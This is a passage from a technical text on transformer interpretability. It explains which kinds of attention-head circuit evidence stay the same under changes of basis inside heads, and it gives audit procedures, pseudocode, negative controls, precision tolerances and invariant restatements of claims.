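Kim multiplies each head's weights by a single number and uses three ranges: 0.5 to 2, 0.25 to 4, and 0.125 to 10. Kim recommends reporting results for all three, because readers may dismiss a large rescaling as artificial, while a small one may understate the problem. The ratios of the largest to the smallest value in these ranges are 4, 16 and 80, which are also sensible condition numbers for A and B.

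One random draw of A is almost always enough to show whether a number computed from products and norms of matrices depends on the basis. If it does, only exceptional choices of A leave it unchanged, and a random draw is very unlikely to hit one. Rankings and decisions need more draws because they stay the same until some score crosses a boundary. We can also search for the transformation that changes the result most. *Preserving gauge invariance in neural networks* (2021) tests both random and optimised transformations on networks that make predictions about lattice models in physics. Ordinary convolutional networks gave much larger errors under transformations optimised to cause the greatest deviation than under random ones. The predictions of networks with the symmetry built in changed only by rounding error in either case.

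### Applying the changes and checking the outputs

Each head should get its own A and B. Doubling W_Q in every head would not change a ranking of heads by the norm of W_Q, but scaling W_Q by a different factor in each head could reverse it.

We then run the original and the rewritten model on the same texts. Kim compares their logits, the scores for each class or token before the final softmax, and counts how often the top prediction changes. For a circuit finding, we should also compare each head's attention pattern and the vector it writes, because a mistake in a head with little influence on the output could otherwise go unnoticed. If the rewriting adds the all-ones direction, we subtract the mean from the written vectors before comparing them. The texts need several tokens, because the first position can attend only to itself, whatever its query and key are.

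The algebra proves that a change to the weights is exact for all inputs. Comparing outputs on a sample of texts catches mistakes in the code, but it doesn't replace that proof.

### Precision and tolerance

Computers round the result of each operation. Let ε be the largest relative error from a single rounding. Multiplying W_Q by A introduces an error of up to about ε times the largest stretch of A, relative to the size of W_Q. When the query meets the key, A^(-T) can magnify this error by the inverse of the smallest stretch. The error in W_QK relative to its norm is therefore at most about

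κ × ε × ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ / ‖W_QK‖,

apart from a moderate factor that depends on the matrix sizes. The last fraction is about √64 = 8 for a head that uses all 64 of its dimensions equally. The table gives κ × ε for κ = 100.

| Number format | ε | κ × ε |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Single precision | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| bfloat16, a common format for large models | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.39 |

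Rounding errors in bfloat16 could obscure the result of the test, but double precision is accurate enough. With κ up to 100, a relative tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ for composition scores is about a thousand times the expected rounding error in double precision. It is also far smaller than the differences that matter, such as the 24 per cent change that the shear made to the faulty score in the worked pair of heads. Logits may need a looser tolerance because later layers can amplify rounding errors.

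If the cause of a difference is unclear, we can repeat a single-precision test in double precision, which reduces ε by a factor of about 500 million. A rounding error should shrink by roughly that much, whereas a real difference will stay the same. Kim ran the preservation checks in single precision, with a faster but less accurate GPU mode switched off. In GPT-2-medium, the logits differed by up to 0.006, although no top prediction changed. If that difference comes from rounding alone, it should fall to about 10⁻¹¹ in double precision. Kim's reference code accepts differences of up to 0.01 by default, which is too loose for a double-precision test.

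Doubling the queries and halving the keys is a useful first check. Multiplying by a power of two normally causes no rounding, so the outputs should match the original model's exactly.

The algebra predicts exact equality, so any difference beyond rounding matters. A significance test is the wrong way to compare the results because it checks whether a difference is larger than chance variation would explain. One draw that moves a score beyond the tolerance is enough to show that the score is basis-dependent. Averaging over many draws could hide this if some raise the score and others lower it. A significance test could also flag a consistent but meaningless rounding error of 10⁻¹⁵. Two heads whose scores differ by less than the tolerance count as tied in a ranking, because rounding alone could swap them.

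### Negative controls

Suppose the code rewrites a copy of the weights but then runs the original model by mistake. The outputs will match perfectly and every finding will appear to be invariant. Negative controls catch such errors. They are rewritings that should change the outputs, such as these:

- multiply W_Q and b_Q by A, and leave the keys alone
- multiply W_V and b_V by B, and leave W_O alone
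- in a rotary model, apply an unrestricted random rotation to the queries and keys.

Wang and Wang's invalid changes to GPT-2 were controls of this kind.

The third control matters because the wrong set of changes can go unnoticed. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) compares optimisers that take a model's symmetries into account during training. On a small task with a rotary model, an optimiser designed for general rotations still reached a final accuracy of 0.955, even though it assumed a symmetry that the model doesn't have. An optimiser designed only for the rotations that commute with the position embedding reached 0.977 and varied half as much between runs.

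Some apparent controls don't work. Forgetting to transform the key bias in GPT-2 changes nothing, and neither does doubling the queries and halving the keys in a rotary model. An unrestricted rotation of a rotary model preserves each position's score with itself, so we have to check attention between different positions.

The measurement also needs a control, and the norm of W_Q can serve as one because a general invertible A should change it. If the norm stays the same, the measuring code probably isn't reading the rewritten weights.

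### The procedure in code

This pseudocode covers head-basis changes in a model like GPT-2. Setting κ to 1 gives rotations.

```
random_rotation(n):
    Q, R = QR factors of an n × n matrix of normal random numbers
    multiply each column k of Q by the sign of R[k, k]
    return Q

random_invertible(n, κ):
    R1, R2 = random_rotation(n), random_rotation(n)
    s = n values from 1/√κ to √κ, evenly spaced on a log scale
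    return R1 diag(s) R2,  R1 diag(1/s) R2    # A and A^(-T)

audit(model, finding, texts, κ, tolerance):
    old = copy of model in double precision
    new = copy of old
    for each head in new:
        A, A_it = random_invertible(d_head, κ)
        B, B_it = random_invertible(d_head, κ)
        W_Q, b_Q = A W_Q, A b_Q
        W_K, b_K = A_it W_K, A_it b_K         # delete for a negative control
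        W_V, b_V = B W_V, B b_V
        W_O = W_O transpose(B_it)
    gap = largest difference in logits, attention patterns
          and head outputs between old and new on texts
    if gap > tolerance: stop, the rewriting is wrong
    return gap, finding(old), finding(new)
```

In a rotary model, A can only scale and rotate each frequency pair. With grouped-query attention, heads that share keys and values must also share A and B.

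### Kim's audit of gradient measurements

Kim calls the original test Gradient Reliability under Reparameterization. Its report consists of four quantities for a given model, rewriting and set of inputs:

- the largest difference in any logit
- the rank correlation between the measurements before and after the rewriting
- the top-k overlap, which is the share of the k highest-ranked components that stay in the top k
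- the change in the decision that follows from the measurement, for instance the overlap between two sets of deleted heads or the difference in accuracy after deleting them.

Kim applied this test to rankings of attention heads by gradient size. Each test rescaled either the query–key or the value–output pair of matrices in every head of a layer, by factors that ranged from 0.125 to 10 across the heads.

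| Models | Task | Audits | Median top-3 overlap | Largest logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA | four language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark | 66 | 1/3 | 0.000015 |
| ViT, an image classifier | CIFAR-10 | 24 | 1/3 | 0.000011 |
| GPT-2-medium | next-token prediction on WikiText-2 | 48 | 1/3 | 0.0065 |
| GPT-2-large | same | 72 | 1/3 | 0.000095 |
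| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | same | 44 | 1/2 | 0.000037 |

The top prediction changed in only one of these 254 audits, at one of about 2,000 positions in GPT-2-large, and Kim attributes the change to rounding. Kim also found unstable gradient rankings in TinyLlama's MLP layers and in six LoRA adapters (small low-rank updates trained while the original weights stay fixed).

The GLUE models have 12 heads per layer, and two random sets of three heads would also share a median of one head. But the rankings weren't random. In a separate set of 324 audits on DistilBERT, the average overlap was 0.512 with factors from 0.125 to 10 and 0.787 with factors from 0.5 to 2, compared with 0.25 for random choices. In the public models that Kim examined, balancing the norms of each pair of matrices takes factors between 0.837 and 1.077, so even the narrower range goes well beyond the imbalance that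 training produced.

The largest effect on accuracy in the GLUE audits was in ELECTRA, on the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Kim ranked all 144 heads by gradient and deleted the lowest 22, first with the original weights and then after rescaling the queries and keys. Before the deletion, the two versions gave the same label for all 128 audited examples. The two sets of deleted heads shared 18 heads. The set chosen with the original weights included every head in the last layer, while the set chosen after rescaling left out two of them. Accuracy was 50.92 per cent after deleting the first set and 94.84 per cent after deleting the second, compared with 95.18 per cent for the full model. The rescaled weights happened to give the better choice of heads to delete, so there is no reason here to prefer the choice given by the weights that training produced.

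This was the largest gap in 14 audits that ranked heads across a whole model. In some other cases, the selected heads differed but accuracy hardly changed. For example, mild rescaling in RoBERTa on the same task changed the selection but led to accuracy gaps below one percentage point. Kim therefore recommends reporting changes in selection and performance separately.

Kim's attention audits multiplied matrices only by single numbers, which would not have exposed the faulty 2021 score. An audit of a circuit should also stretch different directions within a head by different amounts.

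### Why gradients can give any ranking

Kim proves that rescaling can put the heads in any order without changing the model's function. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c scales their gradients by 1/c and c. If the original gradient norms are g_Q and g_K, the head's squared gradient score becomes

S² = g_Q²/c² + c² g_K².

If neither gradient is zero, S² has a minimum of 2 g_Q g_K at c² = g_Q/g_K and grows without limit as c becomes very large or very small. We can therefore give the head any score from its minimum upwards by choosing c.

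To produce a chosen ranking, we assign each head a different target score in the desired order, with every target above all the heads' minimum scores. We then solve a quadratic equation for c² to find the rescaling that gives each head its target. Rescaling one head doesn't change the other heads' scores or the model's output.

For example, suppose both gradient norms are 2 for the first head and 1 for the second. The heads' scores are then √8 = 2.83 and √2 = 1.41. If we triple the second head's queries and divide its keys by three, its score becomes √(1/9 + 9) = 3.02, which is higher than the first head's.

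Kim tested the construction on DistilBERT and exactly reversed the ranking of the 12 heads in one layer. The factors ranged from 0.159 to 4.53. No prediction changed, and the logits differed by less than 0.00001. In models with grouped-query attention, the theorem applies to whole groups.

The same argument applies to any circuit measure that grows when a single stored matrix is scaled up. For example, if we rank earlier heads by the raw norm ‖W_K² W_O¹‖, we can put them in any order by scaling their output matrices and scaling their value matrices by the inverse factors, as long as none of the norms is zero.

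### An audit of the induction circuit

A two-layer model without MLPs is a good place to try the procedure because researchers already know what its induction circuit does. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) similarly uses the circuit to test whether a language model can rediscover the analysis unprompted.

Yamagiwa and colleagues examined attn-only-2l, a model of this kind in the TransformerLens library. The model has LayerNorm before each layer and before the token scores. They selected the two strongest previous-token heads and the two strongest induction heads. The Projection Kernel for keys was high when either previous-token head was paired with the top induction head, and low for all other pairs. Key-composition was high for only one of those two pairs. An audit should therefore first check that the finding holds in the original weights, since a claim can be independent of the basis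 and still be false.

Suppose we choose the pair with the high score and feed the model a sequence of random tokens that later repeats. The table gives the outcome the algebra predicts for each claim, assuming position information enters before the query and key matrices, as in GPT-2. The last column refers to moving a factor between LayerNorm's learned scale and the matrices that read from it.

| Claim | Rotations inside heads | General invertible changes inside heads | Factor moved into or out of the scale |
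|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts tokens better the second time round | same | same | same |
| The earlier head attends to the previous token, the later head to the token after the first copy | same | same | same |
| Removing the earlier head's output weakens the later head's attention to its target | same | same | same |
| The pair has the highest key-composition, from folded and centred weights | same | same | same |
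| The pair has the highest key-composition, from stored weights | same | same | can change |
| The pair has the highest simplified score (W_K² and W_O¹ in place of W_QK² and W_OV¹), from folded and centred weights | same | can change | same |
| The later head has the largest key weights in its layer | same | can change | can change |
| The two heads have the largest query and key gradients in their layers | same | can change | can change |
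| Coordinate 12 of the later head's keys signals the preceding token | can change | can change | same |

These are untested predictions for this model, and related tests exist for only a few rows. Kim's audits are relevant to the gradient row, but they covered only scaling and used other models. Kim also ranked heads by how much removing each one changed the output, which resembles the removal row. The top three heads stayed the same in all 66 GLUE audits and all 164 audits of next-token models. For key-composition from stored weights, the closest evidence is Yamagiwa and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 small before and after folding and centring.

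If an entry marked "same" changes beyond the tolerance, the code is wrong, because algebraically that entry cannot change. Whether an entry marked "can change" does so depends on the trained weights and on how far apart the leading heads' scores are, so a ranking may survive one draw and be reversed by another.

For the negative control, we rotate the queries of all the second-layer heads and leave their keys unchanged. The heads should no longer be able to match a token with its earlier copy, so the model should lose most of its advantage on the repeated tokens. The Projection Kernel for keys will stay the same, because it doesn't involve W_Q. If we checked only that score, we would wrongly conclude that the rotated model is equivalent to the original.

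Anyone publishing the result should report the model and library version, whether the weights were folded and centred, the types of rewriting, the condition numbers and the number of draws. They should also report the largest difference in the outputs, the largest change in each finding, and the same two figures for the negative controls.

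## Which kinds of circuit evidence pass the test and which fail

Whether evidence passes depends mostly on the quantities used to calculate it. Evidence that uses only W_QK, W_OV, attention patterns and vectors in the residual stream, including those that heads write, passes under every head-basis change. Evidence that uses lengths or angles inside a head passes under rotations but usually fails under general invertible changes. Evidence that refers to single coordinates inside a head fails under both.

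The verdicts below apply to models like GPT-2, where A and B can be any invertible matrices. Rotary models allow fewer changes to queries and keys, so some evidence that fails for GPT-2 passes for them.

### Single entries, norms and sparsity

A single entry of W_Q changes under almost any rotation. The norm of W_Q and rankings of heads by gradient size stay the same under rotations but not under general invertible changes of basis.

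Sparsity, the share of weights that are exactly zero, fails under both kinds of change. In the worked example with two heads, the later head's W_Q and W_K together have four nonzero entries. The 45-degree rotation raises this to eight, and the shear to six.

We can also create zeros in a dense head without making it any simpler. Suppose the first 64 columns of W_Q in a GPT-2 head form an invertible matrix. If A is the inverse of that matrix, the new W_Q begins with a 64 × 64 identity matrix, which contains 4,032 zeros, about 8 per cent of the entries in W_Q. If A is a rotation instead, it can make the same block triangular, which gives 2,016 zeros.

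Training a weight-sparse transformer forces most of its weights to be zero. Researchers can describe a circuit in such a model as a small graph, in which each node is one coordinate and each edge is one nonzero weight. The number of edges depends on the basis in which the weights are stored. Reordering or rescaling the coordinates inside a head preserves it, but other changes of basis generally don't.

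A basis-free version of the claim would give the smallest number of edges in any equivalent model, which is hard to compute. Without that number, the paper should say that its edge count refers to the basis that sparse training produced. It can still make a basis-free claim about what the small circuit does. If the model performs the task after we remove all the weights outside the circuit, rewriting the remaining weights in an equivalent form doesn't change its performance, because the pruned model still computes the same function.

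### Deleting one dimension of a head

A researcher might set coordinate i of a head's value vectors to zero and observe how much the head changes. This removes one piece of W_OV, the product of column i of W_O and row i of W_V. Kim proves that one can learn almost nothing about the head from the sizes of these pieces. If the rank of W_OV equals the head dimension, and that dimension is at least two, a change of basis can give the deleted piece any norm at or above the smallest nonzero singular value of W_OV.

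The proof starts from the fact that every possible piece has the form W_O u v^T W_V, where u and v are any vectors with v^T u = 1. The right choice of u and v brings a piece's norm down to the smallest singular value. We can also make the norm as large as we like by adding to v a long enough vector perpendicular to u, which keeps v^T u = 1.

The earlier head in the worked pair shows both effects:

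| Norm of the piece removed from W_OV | Original | After the 45-degree rotation | After the shear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 deleted | 2 | 1.58 | 2.83 |
| Coordinate 2 deleted | 1 | 1.58 | 2.24 |

In the original basis, coordinate 1 looks twice as important as coordinate 2, but after the rotation they look equally important. Kim also shows that the full set of pieces stays the same, apart from labels, only if the change of basis merely reorders and rescales the coordinates.

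In a rotary model, deleting a whole frequency pair from the queries and keys passes the test, because the allowed changes never mix pairs. Deleting one coordinate of a pair still fails, because the allowed changes include rotations within the pair, which mix its two coordinates.

### Comparing single factors

In the worked pair, the shear raised the simplified composition score, which compares W_K with W_O, from 0.825 to 0.856. Other changes of basis can move the score much further. If we stretch the later head's basis until all the rows of W_K point in nearly the same direction, and do the same to the columns of W_O, the score approaches the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions. We can choose any direction from each subspace, so the score can come as close as we like to zero or to its upper limit, the cosine of the first principal angle. In the worked pair the two subspaces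 coincide, so the score can take any value between 0 and 1.

The Projection Kernel passes because the subspaces themselves don't change. Yamagiwa and colleagues also use the subspaces to label heads with tokens. They apply the model's final LayerNorm to a head's weight matrix, project each token's output vector onto the resulting subspace, and list the tokens with the longest projections. This subspace doesn't depend on the basis if LayerNorm only rescales the matrix's columns and applies a fixed linear map to them. But if it also adds its learned shift β to each column, the subspace depends on which columns we started with, and therefore on the basis.

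### Copying scores and other evidence from the products

An induction head has to copy the token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues test for copying with the matrix W_U W_OV W_E, where W_E contains the vectors that represent tokens at the input and W_U turns the final stream vector into token scores. This matrix has one row and one column for each vocabulary item, and its entries give the effect of each attended token on the score of each possible next token. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but Elhage and colleagues found eigenvalues that indicate significant copying in 10 of the 12 heads of a one-layer model.

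A copying score summarises the eigenvalues of W_U W_OV W_E, for example by dividing their sum by the sum of their absolute values. It passes under every head-basis change because W_OV doesn't change. Unlike composition scores, it also stays the same under an arbitrary stretch M of the residual stream, where the architecture allows one. W_E becomes M W_E, W_OV becomes M W_OV M^(-1), and W_U becomes W_U M^(-1), so M cancels in the product.

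Researchers sometimes use the eigenvalues of W_OV alone. These also don't change under a stretch, but in a model with LayerNorm we must first fold the LayerNorm scale into W_V. We don't need to centre W_O, because W_O W_V D_γ C has the same nonzero eigenvalues as W_V D_γ C W_O, where C removes anything added to W_O along the all-ones direction.

A high copying score does not prove copying, however. Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (−1, 4) and (−2, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, which give the highest possible copying score, but the first token lowers its own logit by 1.

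The singular values and singular vectors of W_QK and W_OV also pass. Singular vectors have an arbitrary sign, and when two singular values are equal, their singular vectors can be any perpendicular pair in the corresponding plane. These ambiguities come from the decomposition, not from the head basis. The singular vectors of W_V alone fail, since a shear of the head basis changes the directions that W_V reads most strongly.

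*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* predicts which heads in rotary models are induction heads from products of their query and key weights. For a range of distances t, it computes the squared norm of W_Q^T (R_t − I) W_K, the part of the score matrix that depends on distance, and divides it by the squared norm of W_QK. Across four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the average ratio had a rank correlation of −0.55 to −0.74 with how strongly heads behaved like induction heads on repeated random text. Induction heads match content, so it makes sense that position affects them little. The ratio passes the test under all the changes that a rotary model allows. However, a low ratio alone does not identify an induction head.

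### Attention patterns and vectors inside the head

Attention patterns pass because they depend on queries and keys only through their dot products. But they can be misleading, because a head with nothing to match often attends to a default position, such as the first token, and moves little information from it. Elhage and colleagues therefore display value-weighted patterns, which multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position. Rotating the value space preserves this length, but other invertible changes of basis generally do not.

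An attention pattern weighted by the lengths of the value vectors v_j depends on the basis. Suppose the earlier head in the worked pair attends equally to two positions, with stream vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Both value vectors have length 1, so the weighted pattern is even. After the shear, their lengths are 1 and 1.41, so the second position appears to matter more. But the vectors that reach the residual stream, W_O v_j, have lengths 2 and 1 in both versions, so the first position contributes twice as much. Weighting the pattern by the length of W_O v_j instead of v_j removes the dependence on the basis.

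*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that combines several kinds of evidence about attention heads in large models. One of its views applies principal component analysis (PCA) to a head's queries, keys and outputs. PCA finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, so plotting the vectors along the first few can reveal clusters. For one head in Claude Haiku 3.5, the plots separated three behaviours: linking the two tokens of a year such as 1776, linking the parts of a long word, and attending from one line break to an earlier one.

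The plot of the outputs passes because it uses vectors in the residual stream. The plots of queries and keys pass only if A is a rotation. With a free choice of A, we could make a head's keys vary equally in every direction, leaving PCA no main direction to find, or make any direction we chose the first principal component. Luger and colleagues use PCA only to generate hypotheses and warn that a head could in principle make it very misleading. A change of basis can make it misleading without altering the head's behaviour. But if a flat boundary separates two clusters of keys, some flat boundary still separates them after any invertible change of basis, so the claim that the clusters are linearly separable passes even when the plot no longer shows them.

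Cosines between vectors inside a head need similar care. Another head in the same study attends from a country to places that don't belong to it. After the mean vectors were subtracted, the cosine between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47 across countries, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere. A general change of basis preserves the dot product of a query and a key but changes their lengths, so the sign of each cosine passes the test but its size does not. The study's direct test of the behaviour passes completely. Luger and colleagues used 185 sentences that listed four cities from one country and one foreign city, and in 98 per cent of them the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own.

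The cosine between two keys is weaker evidence, since even its sign can change. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of zero before the shear and −0.71 after it. Luger and colleagues use such cosines to find features that a head treats like "correct answer", by projecting feature directions through the head's key weights and looking for close neighbours. An invertible change could give a feature different neighbours. We can avoid this by averaging (q^T k₁)(q^T k₂) over queries q from real text, which compares how the head's queries score the two keys, because those scores don't depend on the basis.

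### Ablation, path patching and causal scrubbing

Causal evidence comes from changing something inside the model and measuring the effect. An intervention passes if we get the same result whether we intervene before or after changing the basis. Replacing an entire key vector with the key from another text passes, because A^(-T) multiplies both keys. Replacing it with an average key or multiplying it by a number also passes. Adding noise of a fixed length in a uniformly random direction passes only under rotations. Setting one coordinate to zero fails under both rotations and general invertible changes of basis.

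Interventions on attention patterns, MLP neurons and whole head outputs pass the test, because changing the basis inside a head does not affect these quantities. A head's output has no privileged basis, but we can replace the whole vector without choosing one.

**Whole-head ablation** removes or replaces a head's output. It passes under head-basis changes, as in Kim's audits, where the ranking of heads by ablation stayed the same. In models with biases, however, we can move the constant W_O b_V from the head's output into the output bias b_O. Setting the head's output to zero removes the constant before this move but not after it, so the measured effect can differ. Replacing the output with its average over many texts gives the same result before and after the move.

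Ablation also takes the division into heads as given. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that one head is equivalent to two heads with the same W_QK, whose output–value matrices are αW_OV and (1 − α)W_OV. With α = 3, one head writes three times the original output and the other writes −2 times it, so removing either changes the residual stream more than removing the original head would. We can rewrite a model this way only if it has an unused head or two heads that already share W_QK, so a typical orbit doesn't include such splits.

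**Path patching** tests one connection at a time. To test whether an induction head uses the previous-token head's output in its keys, we replace that output, o, with the same head's output on another text, o', but only in the induction head's key input. If we hold the normalisation fixed, the key changes by W_K (o' − o). A head-basis change multiplies this difference by A^(-T), along with the rest of the key, and the patched attention scores are the same in both versions.

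Elhage and colleagues used a related method to measure the effect of value-composition across a whole model. They recorded all the attention patterns, then ran the model again with those patterns fixed and replaced the heads' outputs with saved ones. By repeating this, they could remove paths through two or more heads. These paths mattered little in their two-layer model. This evidence passes because it uses only attention patterns and head outputs.

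**Causal scrubbing** evaluates a whole hypothesis about a circuit. A researcher states which parts of the computation shouldn't matter, runs those parts on other texts, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. This evidence passes the test when the hypothesis refers to heads, token positions and the paths between them, but fails when the hypothesis says, for example, that only the first ten coordinates of a key matter.

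### Query–key attributions

An attention pattern shows where a head attends but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention scores in terms of features, which are directions in the residual stream that often have a recognisable meaning. The features come from sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate each stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

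If the stream vector at the query position contains feature f with strength a, and the one at the key position contains feature g with strength b, the pair contributes

a b f^T W_QK g

to the attention score. Adding up all the pairs, along with terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder misses, gives the full score. Each contribution passes under head-basis changes because W_QK does.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and predicts "Sally". The attributions showed that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only from the input those heads used to compute their keys. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and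 predicted common names for aunts instead. This intervention also passes because it changes the stream vector before W_K multiplies it, so the researcher doesn't need to choose any direction inside the head.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate each head's share of the connection between two features, which they call its head loading. For a source feature f and a target feature g, it is g^T W_OV f multiplied by the attention weight and the strengths of the two features. Head loading passes the test under head-basis changes. If we stretch the residual stream in a model without normalisation and transform the features to match, the query–key contribution stays the same because M cancels on both sides of W_QK. The head loading changes because it takes a dot product with g in the residual stream, which requires a measure of length.

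Some query–key terms can change without affecting attention. In a model with key biases and no rotary embeddings, b_K doesn't affect the attention pattern, so changing b_K could give the interaction between a query feature and the key bias almost any value. Subtracting each term's average over the source positions removes this ambiguity and leaves the part that can affect where the head attends. In rotary models, the calculation should use W_Q^T R_t W_K for the actual distance t.

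### Patching part of a query or value vector

Sometimes a researcher suspects that only part of a head's value vector carries the information of interest, such as the identity of the previous token. Subspace patching replaces that part with the corresponding part from another text. If z is the original vector, z' is the other one, and P projects onto the chosen subspace, the patched vector is

z + P(z' − z).

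The usual choice for P is an orthogonal projection, which leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace unchanged. But a general change of basis doesn't preserve right angles. If we multiply the vectors by B, the original patch becomes B P B^(-1), which projects onto the transformed subspace but is generally no longer orthogonal, so using the orthogonal projection in the new basis would be a different experiment.

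In the worked pair, let the subspace be the first coordinate of the earlier head's value vectors, and let z' − z = (0, 1). The original patch does nothing, because the difference is perpendicular to the subspace. The shear changes the difference to (1, 1) and leaves the first axis where it was. An orthogonal patch now changes the vector by (1, 0), which adds a vector of length 2 to the head's output. That is twice the length of the smaller output in the earlier attention example, even though the model, the two texts and the subspace are the same.

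A subspace doesn't fully specify a patch, so a basis-free report must also specify which complementary subspace stays fixed. For a one-dimensional patch, P = u v^T with v^T u = 1, so the report would give both u, the direction that the patch changes, and v, the vector that determines the size of the change. Under a change of basis, u becomes Bu and v becomes B^(-T) v, and the result stays the same.

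Some methods, such as distributed alignment search, look for the best subspace instead of choosing it in advance. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation and swaps some of the rotated coordinates. Rotating the head's basis leaves the set of candidate patches unchanged, but shearing it produces a different set, and the best patch in one set may have no equivalent in the other. This is less of a problem in the residual stream of a model with normalisation, where the allowed changes of basis preserve angles.

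### Autoencoders trained on value vectors

A sparse autoencoder can also decompose the value vectors inside a head, or their weighted sums. It is trained to minimise the squared error between each vector z and its approximation ẑ, plus a penalty for using many features. Rewriting the model changes the squared error from |z − ẑ|² to |B(z − ẑ)|². A rotation leaves this error unchanged, but a stretch makes errors in some directions count more than before.

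We can adapt a trained autoencoder to the rewritten model by multiplying its feature directions by B and making the inverse change where it reads the vectors. Every feature then has the same strength as before on every text, so a claim such as "this feature is active on surnames" passes. But a new autoencoder trained on the rewritten model may find different features, because training minimises a different error. The claim that training an autoencoder on this head produces a surname feature therefore depends on the basis. Even after a rotation, training may end differently if the optimiser treats each coordinate separately, as the widely used Adam does.

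To make the training objective basis-free, we can measure the error in the head's output, |W_O (z − ẑ)|², and set the size of each feature by the length of the vector it writes to the residual stream. For queries, we can use the average squared error in their dot products with keys from real text.

Luger and colleagues discuss three ways of decomposing an entire attention layer: autoencoders on its output, multi-token transcoders and low-rank sparse attention. The methods handle attention patterns differently, but all learn many simple units that each read one direction and write one direction. If these units are trained on the vectors that the layer reads from and writes to the residual stream, head-basis changes don't affect their training. A paper should state which vectors it used, because "attention output" can mean the vectors either before or after W_O.

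### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition splits the weights, rather than the activations, into components. For example, it might write W_Q as a sum of matrices u_c v_c^T, each of which reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction inside the head. The aim is for the model to need only a few components on any given input.

Suppose we already have such a decomposition. A head-basis change replaces each u_c with A u_c, and the new components add up to the new W_Q. Removing a component has the same effect on every attention score as before. The number of components, the inputs on which each one matters and the directions v_c that they read also stay the same, so all of this evidence passes the test.

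The sizes of the components fail under general changes, because A can lengthen one u_c and shorten another. This affects training if the method penalises large components. It can also affect training if the method penalises the squared difference between the stored weights and the sum of the components, because A changes how much each part of that difference adds to the penalty. This penalty is zero in every basis when the sum is exact, but during training the sum is only approximate. Similarity between components of W_Q, measured by the angle between their u_c vectors, has the same problem as the cosine between two keys.

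A basis-free method would measure approximation error and component importance by their effects on attention scores, head outputs or predictions. It could also decompose W_QK and W_OV directly. A paper that reports component sizes from single matrices should state that those sizes refer to the stored weights.

### Evidence and transformations

The table assumes that we carry subspaces, trained autoencoders and components over to the new basis. It covers only changes of basis inside heads, so the qualifications about biases and normalisation still apply.

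| Evidence | Rotations inside heads | General invertible changes inside heads |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights, sparsity, edge counts in weight-sparse circuits | fails | fails |
| Deleting one dimension of a head | fails | fails |
| Norm of W_Q or W_K alone, gradient rankings | passes | fails |
| Similarity of W_K and W_O | passes | fails |
| Composition scores, Projection Kernel | passes | passes |
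| Copying scores, singular vectors of W_QK and W_OV | passes | passes |
| Attention patterns | passes | passes |
| Attention weighted by the length of the value vector | passes | fails |
| Attention weighted by the length of the output vector | passes | passes |
| PCA of queries or keys, cosine between two keys | passes | fails |
| Cosine between a query and a key | passes | only the sign passes |
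| Whole-head ablation, path patching, causal scrubbing of heads and paths | passes | passes |
| Query–key attributions, head loadings | passes | passes |
| Subspace patching with an orthogonal projection | passes | fails |
| Subspace patching with both subspaces stated | passes | passes |
| What a finished autoencoder's features respond to | passes | passes |
| Which features a new autoencoder finds in value vectors | passes, apart from optimiser effects | fails |
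| Effect of removing a parameter component | passes | passes |
| Size of a parameter component | passes | fails |

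## Replacing a finding that fails: invariant measures and fixed bases

A finding that changes when we rewrite the weights may still contain something true about the model. To recover it, we can restate the finding using a quantity that no allowed rewriting changes, or we can fix one basis by a rule, compute the finding in that basis and report the rule.

An invariant restatement suits claims about what a head does, because it holds for every equivalent version of the model. Work that needs coordinates, such as training a sparse autoencoder on a head's value vectors, is better suited to a fixed basis. Two teams that use the same rule to fix the basis start from the same coordinates, even if their copies of the model came in different bases.

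### Restating a claim about a head

| Claim that depends on the head basis | Invariant restatement |
|---|---|
| The head has the largest key weights in its layer | The head has the largest W_QK in its layer |
| One head's W_K resembles another head's W_O | The two heads have high key-composition, or a high Projection Kernel (overlap of subspaces) |
| Two keys point in similar directions | Queries from real text give the two keys similar scores |
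| Coordinate 12 of the keys signals the preceding token | The keys read this signal along a stated direction of the residual stream |
| The head has the largest gradients | Removing the head changes the logits most |

The restated claim is a new claim, so we have to test it again. For instance, a head can have large key weights but a small W_QK if its query weights are tiny.

To restate the claim about coordinate 12, let w be the vector that picks out this coordinate, so that the signal is w^T k. Since k = W_K x, the signal is also (W_K^T w)^T x. After a head-basis change, k becomes A^(-T) k and the vector that picks out the same signal becomes Aw, but W_K^T w stays the same because A cancels. This vector is row 12 of the original W_K, and we can publish it as a direction in the residual stream. To show that the head also uses the signal, we can measure how much the signal raises q^T k for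 queries from real text.

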